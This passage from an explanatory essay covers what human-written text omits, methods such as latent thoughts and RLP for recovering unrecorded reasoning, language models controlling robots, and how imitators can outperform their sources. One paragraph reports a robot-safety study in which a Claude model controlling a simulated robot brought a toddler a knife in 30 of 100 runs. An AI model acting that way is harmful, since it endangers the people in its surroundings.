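Physics textbooks contain the formula for balancing a bicycle, but text leaves out how far a rider's arms move in response to what the rider feels from one moment to the next. Asking cyclists to write more would not help much, because they are not conscious of most of what their nervous systems do.

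People can record such skills in other ways. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer explains that a person remotely guides a robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots learned both from video demonstrations. This is still imitation learning, but from demonstrations instead of text. The hundreds of demonstrations give a rough idea of how much an instruction like "put the key in the lock" leaves out.

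### Facts too obvious to mention

People also leave out things they could easily say. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used counts from about a trillion words of web text to compare how often people write about things with how often those things happen. They call the mismatch reporting bias.

| Phrase | Times in web text | Phrase | Times in web text |
|---|---|---|---|
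| "murdered" | 2.8 million | "breathed" | 0.7 million |
| "was late" | 369,000 | "was on time" | 24,000 |
| "my head", "her head" etc. | 18.9 million | "my spleen", "her spleen" etc. | 47,000 |

In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 1,200 times as often as planes, but one collection of web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue or that a man has one leg, but not that a pencil is yellow or that a man has two legs. They also write about what interests them. Some facts go unstated because everyone learned them before they could talk, such as the fact that you can't grab something out of reach.

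The paper was about programs that gathered facts by counting statements. A language model is less affected by the bias because it can learn from sources such as anatomy textbooks, which state that people have spleens even though other writing rarely mentions it. The bias is more harmful when hardly any writing of any kind states the fact.

Picture captions are useful for studying what people leave out, because a researcher can compare the words with the picture. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines the captions used to train vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. It estimates that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, describe where one thing is in relation to another. Negation is equally rare, since people seldom mention what a picture doesn't show. By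 comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 per cent of captions.

Models trained on LAION did badly on the missing subjects. In one test, they had to choose among four captions that differed only in whether one object was on, under, left of or right of another. The smallest model chose correctly 31 per cent of the time and the largest 28 per cent, where guessing would give 25. On negation they scored about 12 per cent, well below chance, because they tended to ignore the word "not". More data and larger models brought little or no improvement on either test.

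In the most useful part of the study, Kamath and colleagues had people write captions for the same 100 pictures under different instructions and counted the captions that contained each kind of information.

| Instructions to the caption writers | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those of COCO, a standard image collection | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Those of PixMo, which ask for numbers and positions of objects | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
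| The researchers' own, which ask for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The COCO instructions told people not to describe the past or future, which helps explain the 2 in the last column. But a fourth set of instructions, which asked about objects and their positions, also produced no such captions. People can write these things but usually do so only when asked.

Stronger vision-language models have closed much of the gap. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 98 per cent on position and 97 per cent on before and after, though only 65 per cent on negation. People scored 100 on all of them. OpenAI has not published its training data, so the scores don't show whether o1 improved through better captions, more text or something else.

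### Senses and movement

A caption can leave out what the reader can see in the picture. Smells, textures and movements are harder to convey, and writers mostly rely on readers having experienced them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this sensory and motor knowledge models acquire in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

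They used two existing surveys in which more than 4,000 people had rated English words on numerical scales, and gave four models nearly the same instructions. The analysis covered about 4,400 words and 18 scales:

- Seven scales did not ask about a particular sense or movement. They included how pleasant, exciting or abstract a word is.
- Six asked how much people experience the thing through touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste or sensations inside the body.
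- Five asked how much they experience it through actions of the feet, hands, mouth, torso or head.

Because people disagree with one another about such ratings, the researchers counted a model as matching people on a scale if its ratings agreed with an individual's about as well as another person's did.

| Kind of scale | Matches, all four models | Matches, the two text-only models |
|---|---|---|
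| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 6 of 14 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 learned from text alone. GPT-4, which also learned from images, produced all six matches in the bottom two rows. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest on scales that correlate with vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to picture. That suggests the images helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. Gemini 1.0 also trained on images but matched people on none of the sensory or movement scales.

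Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially poor results on movement. People may write less about movement, or understanding it may depend more on having a body. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also tested only models from 2023, and it tested ratings, which are very different from actions. GPT-4 still showed some knowledge of movement, even though it didn't match people. Its ratings for the use of hands and arms had a correlation of 0.66 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.93 for pleasantness.

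### Who writes and what survives

Most people who have ever lived are missing from human-written text because they could not write. By a common estimate, only about one adult in eight could read and write in 1820. Farmers, potters and midwives taught largely by showing, and much of what they knew disappeared or survives only in descriptions by outsiders.

Much of what people did write is also gone. Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, of which seven survive complete. Copyists kept the works that teachers and readers wanted, and AI developers now select further by filtering web pages for quality before training.

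People are more likely to record successes. Gordon and Van Durme found "won the academy award" about 15,000 times and "nominated for the academy award" about 4,600 times, although there are usually five nominees for each winner. They also report that Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its knowledge base from that time was.

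A language model is unlikely to make that mistake, since plenty of books discuss ordinary lives in the past. Selection is harder to correct for when the missing cases left no trace. Someone who reads only the memoirs of successful founders can't tell how many people followed the same advice and went bankrupt.

### Thought without language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue from several kinds of evidence that thinking mostly does not take place in words. If it did, text would be a sample of thought, and these omissions would matter less.

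Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can no longer produce or understand sentences but can still solve mathematical problems, plan, and reason about cause and effect. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond to language are largely inactive during arithmetic, logic problems and reading computer code. Deaf children who spend years with little access to any language are slower to develop some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics and build detailed knowledge of the world. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, often have intellectual disabilities but close to normal language.

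Not all patients fit this account. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports on a large group of patients who tried to sort cards by a rule they had to discover. Seventy per cent completed at least two of the task's six rounds, but nobody with severely impaired language did. Many patients who had lost mainly their grammar did well, which suggests that word meanings matter more to reasoning than grammar does. However, a stroke can also damage neighbouring areas that have other functions, so a few patients who reason well without language are better evidence than many who have lost both language and reasoning.

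Language and thought are also less clearly separated in healthy brains. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* found that language areas respond when people judge events in pictures. Its evidence that people can do the task without those areas came from two people with global aphasia, neither of whom could name a single picture aloud. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that people can think without language, but that it can improve their thinking, as when someone rehearses a conversation about democracy. Watumull goes much further in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* and argues that language creates thoughts.

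If Fedorenko and colleagues are broadly right, text is a product of thinking, and much of that thinking is never put into words, even in the thinker's head. That would make the second premise of the shortcut argument weaker than it looks.

A learner that sees only language may still be able to learn to reason. The patients had bodies, senses and years of experience before they lost language. A text-only model has only language, so their cases don't show what it can learn. A neural network also doesn't have to separate language from reasoning as a brain does. If reasoning about the plot helps it to predict the next word of a story, training will favour parameters that do that reasoning. Kyle Mahowald, a linguist, told The New York Times in 2024 that he suspected language models were coming to resemble the brain's language areas while falling short on reasoning. Systems built on such models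 have since improved on published results in mathematics, so they don't lack reasoning in general.

Fedorenko and colleagues also call language a powerful tool for passing on cultural knowledge, and they argue that language-deprived children are harmed partly because they miss out on this knowledge. A model that learns from text has access to an enormous amount of it.

### Inferring what nobody wrote

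A model can work out some of what writers leave unsaid. What people write depends on the world and on what they were thinking, so a good enough predictor has to model those causes. The sentence "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses usually break, since the word "but" would make little sense otherwise. Gordon and Van Durme collected several such patterns. "Both my legs hurt" suggests that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that they normally sleep every day.

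In mathematical terms, let c stand for the unstated circumstances. The best possible prediction is

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(c | text so far) × p(next token | c, text so far)

where the sum runs over all the circumstances that c could be. An ideal predictor therefore behaves as if it weighed up what is probably going on.

Suppose half of all stories about a dropped glass have a stone floor, where 90 per cent of glasses break, and the other half have carpet, where 10 per cent do. The stories never name the floor, but earlier details reveal it. A model that ignores those details can do no better than give each outcome a probability of 0.5, for an average penalty of 0.69. A model that uses them to infer the floor can reduce the penalty to 0.33. But if such a story comes up only once in a million tokens, the inference lowers the average penalty over the whole corpus by less than four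 ten-millionths, so a model may never learn to make it.

Imitating text gives a model no reward for learning some kinds of knowledge. If two cooks crack eggs with slightly different finger movements and everyone would describe them in the same words, a model cannot learn from text which movement is which. Knowledge is absent from text in this strict sense when the text would be the same whatever the truth was. Otherwise it is present, though it may be very hard to learn, and the parity problem is an extreme case of this when the examples give only final answers.

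Human-written text reflects most obvious facts even when nobody states them, because they affect what people say next. A mathematician's discarded ideas are mostly absent, but good judgement about what to try leaves traces in what mathematicians publish. The fine control of a cyclist's arms is almost entirely absent.

Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind understood colour words in much the same way as sighted people, which shows how far inference can go. But the blind participants could also touch, hear, move and ask questions.

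### Language models in control of robots

Robots offer a practical test, because loading a dishwasher requires many of the things that writers omit. But *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published at MIT, points out that systems people still call language models now also work with other kinds of data. Leading models have also learned from images and reinforcement learning, so a success doesn't prove that the necessary knowledge was in text. A failure is more informative, because it means that even the additional training was not enough.

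In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten scored attempts per task in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

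Results differed widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and most usually managed to play a given tune on a toy piano. Astra was also perfect at adding numbers on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart. But across 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

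The piano and the abacus suit a language model well because the hard part is working out which key or bead to move, and the movement itself is simple. With laundry, the goal is easy to state but the movement is hard, because nobody can say exactly how a shirt will fold when a hand closes on it. Fitting the part onto the cart doesn't follow this pattern, since it requires accurate movement and Astra never failed at it.

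Results like these depend heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach in a kitchen the robot had never seen. GPT Astra decided which cartons to throw away and where to look for some medicine, and called on ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The model supplied the kind of knowledge that people write down and relied on the skills for much of what text leaves out.

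Models sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. Plenty of text mentions that pots have handles and what they are for, but 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on a simulated robot contest, describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the instructions added that it should hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

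*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude models the same six everyday situations in two forms. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of a situation, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the contrast with the written versions suggests the models could not reliably apply what they knew to their surroundings.

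These weaknesses may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many robot tests, found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of success on those tasks rose 21-fold. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its rankings, ahead of every system designed for robots, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

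## Methods for recovering unrecorded thought

Text omits much of the thinking behind it. To recover some of that thinking, researchers can use a model to guess the missing thoughts, have people record more of what they do, or measure brain activity. Guessing is by far the cheapest method and has the best evidence of improving language models, but nobody knows how closely the guesses match anyone's real thoughts.

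### Guessing the thoughts behind a passage

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat writing as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They add "latent thoughts" to the training text, which are written guesses at the background knowledge and reasoning that a passage leaves out. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut each document into chunks of about eight sentences.
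2. Show a language model a chunk and the three chunks before it, and ask for the thoughts that lead from the earlier text to the new chunk.
3. Place the thoughts before or after the chunk at random. If they come before it, the learner practises thinking and then writing. If they come after it, the learner practises working out the thoughts from the text.
4. Train the learner on the combined text by ordinary next-token prediction.

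The learner was TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the thoughts. Most versions had a training budget of 8 billion tokens but only 480 million tokens of original maths text to work from. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of original text, without repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
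| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Original text with latent thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Training with latent thoughts helped more than training on 16 times as much human text. But GPT-4o-mini is much stronger than TinyLlama, so its thoughts probably contained knowledge that the original text lacked. The paraphrases with reasoning had the same advantage and produced much of the same gain. The difference between the last two rows is therefore a better measure of how much it helps to attach thoughts to the passages they explain.

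### Using the text to choose between guesses

Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve by writing its own thoughts. They first trained TinyLlama on 240 million tokens with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. It then wrote four possible thoughts for each chunk of a larger collection, and the program picked one at random with probability proportional to

p(thought) × p(chunk | thought) / q(thought | chunk)

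Here p(thought) is the probability of the model writing the thought before it sees the chunk, and q is the probability after it sees the chunk. All three terms also depend on the earlier text. For example, suppose the chunk is the "8" at the end of the restaurant sentence, and the model has written three thoughts. With made-up probabilities, the choice works like this:

| Thought | p(thought) | p("8" given the thought) | q | Chance of being picked |
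|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20 per cent of 40 is 8" | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 89% |
| "It was a small tip" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 9% |
| "The next token is 8" | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 2% |

The third thought predicts the text best, but the model would rarely have written it without seeing the answer. The formula favours thoughts that could have come before the text and led to it.

This is a small search inside imitation learning, in which the model generates varied thoughts and the human text is used to select among them. The researchers trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the selected thoughts, used it to write new ones, and repeated the process. Accuracy on MATH rose for three rounds and was well above that of models trained on the original text alone, even with the same amount of training. Sampling up to eight thoughts per chunk, instead of four, helped further. GSM8K scores fell in later rounds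 when the researchers tested the models by prompting, but not after fine-tuning. The process still needed a stronger model to get started.

### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, removed the stronger model altogether. Their method stops at a token in an ordinary document, has the model write a thought, and then checks whether the thought made the next token easier to predict. The reward is

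ln p(next token | text so far, thought) − ln p(next token | text so far)

If a thought about percentages raises the probability of "8" from 0.05 to 0.95, it gets a reward of 2.9, the natural log of the ratio between them. A useless thought gets about zero, and a misleading one gets a negative reward. The 0.05 comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without writing a thought. Training then works as in GRPO, with a group of thoughts for each token. The method needs no answer key because the document supplies the next token.

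However, this method takes a lot of compute. The model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so it could generate more than 32,000 tokens to learn from one token of human text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore used only one token from each document.

One experiment compared RLP with ordinary training at equal computation to check whether the extra computation explained the gain. Qwen3-1.7B initially averaged 34.2 per cent on a set of maths and science tests. Ordinary training on 6 billion tokens raised this to 38.0 per cent. RLP raised it to 43.4 per cent, although it could use only 170 million tokens for the same computation.

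RLP raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter model from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent. After both versions went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the one trained with RLP scored 68.1 per cent and the other 65.3. The lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, perhaps because the later training also teaches a model to reason before it answers. RLP may therefore mostly teach the model earlier what it would have learned anyway.

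### How far the gains extend

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested inserted thoughts on larger models in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary text, mostly about maths, and the second on about a third as many documents, each followed by a thought. The second model solved 50.1 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 19.2 per cent for the first.

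Qwen3-8B, which was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, generated those thoughts. The second model therefore benefited indirectly from far more text than it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that a developer could start with only 100 billion tokens.

Thoughts help much less when a model already reasons well. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on about 10 billion more tokens, then applied reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model averaged 34.8 per cent on five reasoning tests when the extra text contained thoughts and 16.5 per cent when it didn't. Qwen3-8B was already much better at maths, and training it on text with thoughts lowered its GSM8K score from 90.7 to 63.9. Reinforcement learning on the thoughts then raised the score to 89.1.

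Most of these experiments used maths text and maths tests. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) used general web text and measured how well a small model predicted more of it. Adding 32 thoughts to each document helped as much as having 1.80 times as much human text, while adding 32 paraphrases helped as much as having 1.48 times as much. Placing the paraphrases of a document next to one another raised the paraphrase figure to 1.64, so some of the advantage of thoughts may come from longer documents.

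A stronger model wrote the thoughts here too. If the benefit came only from copying that model, it should shrink as the learner's ability approaches that model's. Kim and colleagues made the learner five times larger and the benefit grew, which suggests that copying does not fully explain it.

### Why an invented thought can be useful

None of these five studies compared the thoughts with a record of what the writers were thinking. Wang and colleagues asked for the thoughts of an expert reading the finished document, not those of its writer. Ruan and colleagues asked for the reasoning behind the text, but their method can only favour thoughts that make the text more likely, so it can't recover a mathematician's failed attempts if they left no trace in the published proof.

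This may not matter much for performance. The partial results in the parity problem would help just as much if the person who labelled the rows had used another method. A learner needs steps that are correct and small enough to learn, and an expert's real thoughts may be neither. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. Training on thoughts written by a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave better results on most tests than training on those of a similar model with 7 billion, possibly because the smaller model's thoughts were easier to learn from.

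An invented thought is a poorer substitute for the real one when the aim is to learn how people work, including how they decide that an idea is hopeless. An invented thought can also be wrong and still lead to the right text. Reinforcement learning on scored answers also produces reasoning that no person wrote, as a later section describes.

### Recording more of the process

People can supply real thoughts by thinking aloud, but slowly. At 150 words a minute, a person produces about 12,000 tokens an hour. Wang and colleagues used a model to generate roughly 67 billion tokens of thoughts, which took about 20,000 hours on A100 graphics chips. Speaking that many tokens would take a person about 5.6 million hours, or 2,800 years of full-time work.

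*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) recorded 640 people as they played the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, a player might say that 8 × 4 − 8 is 24, notice the unused 7, and start again. A written solution would give only (7 − 8/8) × 4. Software transcribed the speech and turned it into a map of each player's search, and these maps agreed moderately well with maps made by people. The researchers studied how people reason and did not train a model on the recordings. Thinking aloud leaves out whatever the speaker isn't aware of.

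Written solutions are easier to collect, and there is good evidence that models learn from them. OpenAI hired people to write math problems with step-by-step solutions for GSM8K, the dataset introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 per cent of the test problems after training on the full solutions, but only 5.2 per cent after training to give the answer directly. The people who wrote the solutions had tidied up the steps for a reader.

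Other records are by-products of work that people do anyway:

- **Edit histories.** *OctoPack* (2023) collected four terabytes of changes that programmers had made to code, with their descriptions. Training on a filtered sample, together with human-written conversations, raised the StarCoder model's score on a set of programming exercises from 33.6 to 46.2 per cent. The conversations make it hard to say how much the edits contributed.
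- **Screen recordings.** *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) used 39,000 tutorial videos from YouTube. A video doesn't list the clicks and keystrokes, so a model inferred 1.52 million of these steps from the pictures. Training on them first raised another model's success rate on computer tasks from 9.3 to 15.8 per cent.
- **First-person video.** *EgoScale* (2026) trained a robot model on more than 20,000 hours of video from people's own viewpoint, labelled with their hand movements. This improved its average success rate by 54 per cent compared with a version that skipped this training.

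These records capture what people did, including some of their mistakes, but not why they did it. Video is most useful for movements that text leaves out. To learn why a programmer deleted a line, researchers still have to rely on a comment or guess.

### Recording the brain

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes training models on brain recordings alongside text. Donoso argues that everything people write or do comes from brain activity, so a recording of that activity could contain information that people never write down. The paper is purely theoretical, and Donoso works at a neurotechnology company.

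The paper proposes two methods. In the first, people judge a model's answers while a machine records activity in regions involved in reward and confidence, such as the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The model's reward then becomes

rating-based reward + α × brain signal − a penalty for changing the model too much

where α sets how much the brain signal counts. In the second, people follow a line of reasoning step by step. Signals from the front of the brain that indicate doubt, or interest in an alternative, would lower the score of a step and could prompt the model to try another path.

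The recording techniques set rough limits on how many bits such signals carry, which Donoso doesn't estimate. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, can locate activity precisely anywhere in the brain, but it typically takes an image every second or two, and someone reading at 240 words a minute reads four to eight words in that time. EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp, is cheap and fast but locates activity only roughly. Electrodes on the surface of the brain are fast and precise but require surgery.

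The first method reduces the recording to one number for each answer. Even if that number could reliably distinguish eight levels of approval, it would carry at most 3 bits, about as much as the earlier estimate for a single token of text. That couldn't replace a text corpus, but it could still be a useful addition to a choice between two answers, which carries at most one bit.

Some experiments suggest that brain data can help. Donoso cites studies in which recordings from as few as six or eight people improved language or hearing models, and a 2026 experiment that used EEG to fit an image generator's output to people's preferences. These were small studies of narrow tasks. For reasoning, Donoso found little beyond one study that used electrodes inside the skull to guide a model in a decision-making task. No experiment in the paper shows that brain recordings make a general-purpose language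 model reason better than text alone does.

Brain recording is the only one of these methods that measures thinking while it happens. But the same brain region can be active for many reasons, so activity in a "confidence" region doesn't prove that someone felt confident. Training would also involve far more answers than anyone could judge in a scanner. Donoso suggests that a second model could learn to predict the brain signal for the rest, but its predictions would again be plausible guesses.

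## How a model can outperform the people it imitates

A model trained only to imitate people can sometimes score higher than every source in its training data, although even a complete record of people's thoughts would include their mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who call this "transcendence", proved in *Transcendence* (2024) that plain imitation can't achieve it if all the sources write about the same things, but that a small change in how the model chooses its answers sometimes can. The change requires no further training and no score for success.

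### Why plain imitation gives only the average

Suppose a model learns from three chess players who find the best move in 50, 60 and 70 per cent of positions, and each player supplies a third of the examples for every kind of position. A perfect imitator then plays as if it picked one of the three at random for each move and did what that player would do. It finds the best move 60 per cent of the time. In general, if k sources have average scores R₁ to Rₖ,

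imitator's score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so the imitator can't beat the best player. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. The proof also assumes that every source is equally likely to have produced any given example, which is rarely true of human writing.

### Turning the average into a vote

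A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate step picks one. Developers control this step with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the program choose the most likely token almost every time.

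Suppose five players face the same position with two possible moves, and three of them would play the first. A model that imitates the group perfectly gives that move a probability of 0.6.

| Temperature | Chance that the model plays the move three of the five prefer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote. If each player is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

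10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

The low-temperature model is therefore right about 68 per cent of the time, although no player is right more than 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right 85 per cent of the time with 25 such players and 98 per cent with 101.

Voting makes things worse if most people are usually wrong. If five people are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time. But when there are more than two options, the wrong answers may split the vote. Suppose two chess players each find the best move with probability 0.4, but otherwise one loses the queen and the other loses a rook. Averaged over the two players, the best move has a probability of 0.4 and each blunder has 0.3. A model imitating both at a temperature near 0 would play the best move, even though each player usually blunders.

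The method can work even with a single source. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low-temperature model outperforms an expert who usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks one at random.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on transformers with 50 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They trained each model on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained only the moves and result of each game, with no board, rules or player ratings. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

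At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Neither beat the best players in its training data at a temperature of 1. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly beat the best players in its data at any temperature.

The model trained on the weakest players chose Stockfish's preferred move 23 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 30 per cent of the time at 0.001. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players may play reasonably well until they make one serious blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the vote removes many of these mistakes.

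Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its players' mistakes were too similar. They measured how much players varied their moves in common positions, and found less variety in the games with higher rating limits. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player falls short of a 2000 player because of gaps in understanding that most 1500 players share. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three models and a measure that leaves out most of the middle of the game.

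The researchers also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Voting on whole answers

A chess move takes only a few characters, but a solution to a maths problem may take thousands of tokens. Karan and Du (2025) explain in *Reasoning with Sampling* that, over so many tokens, lowering the temperature at each one no longer favours the most likely solution. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and the second leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. A low temperature at every token favours the second beginning, because its total probability is 0.6, so the model ends up with a solution half as likely as the best one.

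Karan and Du's method compares longer stretches of text instead. The model writes part of an answer, returns to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The program then accepts or rejects the new version, using a rule that favours text to which the model assigns high probability, and repeats the process. This sharpens the model's output without training or an outside score. On competition maths it nearly matched a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports similar improvements with a method that runs more than ten times faster.

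Karan and Du show that base models can do more than ordinary sampling reveals. They do not demonstrate transcendence, because they compared their results with those of other models, not with those of the people whose text the models were trained on.

### Choosing the right source

People write more about some subjects than others, and this gives an imitator another way to beat its sources. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. If half the questions are about each field, both score 60 per cent overall. A perfect imitator's score depends on who writes about what:

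| Share of the text in each field that its expert wrote | Imitator's score at temperature 1 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 95% | 87% |

A legal question resembles text that the lawyer usually wrote, so the model mostly answers as the lawyer would, without any need for a vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "skill selection" and calls the removal of errors by voting "skill denoising". The paper proves that, with two sources, a plain imitator can beat both only if the source that is better on a question also tends to be more likely to have written about it.

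To test both effects, Abreu and colleagues created an imaginary world with about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. Each simulated writer believed some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs by these writers. Because all the names were invented, GPT-2 could not have learned the facts in pretraining.

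In the denoising test, the writers' errors were random. With 100 writers who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. About 20 writers gave the true answer to each question, while the other 80 mostly gave different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single writer.

For the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each writer knowledge of 1 or 10 per cent of the whole. With enough writers, the model became almost perfectly accurate. It also did better when writers kept more closely to what they knew. But even the least disciplined writers included a fact from a subject they knew nothing about only a fifth as often as one from a subject they had mastered, and many people on the internet are less careful than that.

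*Mixture of Masters* (2026) built selection into a chess model. It trained separate networks on the games of individual grandmasters, and another component learned which networks to rely on in each position. The combined model scored up to 3 points higher, on the paper's scale, than a single network made by averaging the separate networks' parameters. It also beat versions whose networks had learned from random mixtures of the games, so the differences between players were useful. The individual networks scored 58 to 66 points against Stockfish's lowest level, which a real grandmaster would beat nearly every time. The result supports selection, but the model did not outperform the grandmasters it imitated.

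### Combining what different people know

Sometimes no single source can answer a question, but several together could. One person may know who wrote a film, and another may know which award that writer won, but neither can say which award the film's writer won. Abreu and colleagues call a model's success in such cases skill generalization.

The experiment used the same imaginary world and a Llama model with a billion parameters. The training text contained single facts and 80,000 examples that each combined two facts known to the same writer. The test questions combined facts that no single writer knew together.

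| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Simple guessing strategy, such as naming the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Model that answers directly | 34% |
| Same, with the single facts phrased in more varied ways | 37% |
| Model that first names the connecting person or thing | over 60% |

The model knew nearly all the individual facts, so it must have had trouble combining them. Writing down the connecting entity helped because it split a question that nobody could answer into two that somebody could. The partial results in the parity problem helped in a similar way.

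Abreu and colleagues explain why a model might learn to combine facts. Storing every combined answer would take a table of 80,000 entries. Storing the single facts would take only 54,500, and the model could look up one fact and then use the result to look up another. If training favours simple solutions, the model should learn the smaller table, and the same method would then work on new combinations. The 34 per cent score suggests that in practice training favours simple solutions only weakly. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added combined examples, but a single person knows a limited number of pairs of facts.

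The paper leaves out what it calls skill discovery. In all three of the modes it covers, the sources already contain the right answer or the facts needed to work it out.

### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

So far the aim has been to make better use of what the sources know. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that prediction can also require abilities the sources never had. He was responding to the common belief that a model trained on human text has no reason to become more capable than the people who wrote it.

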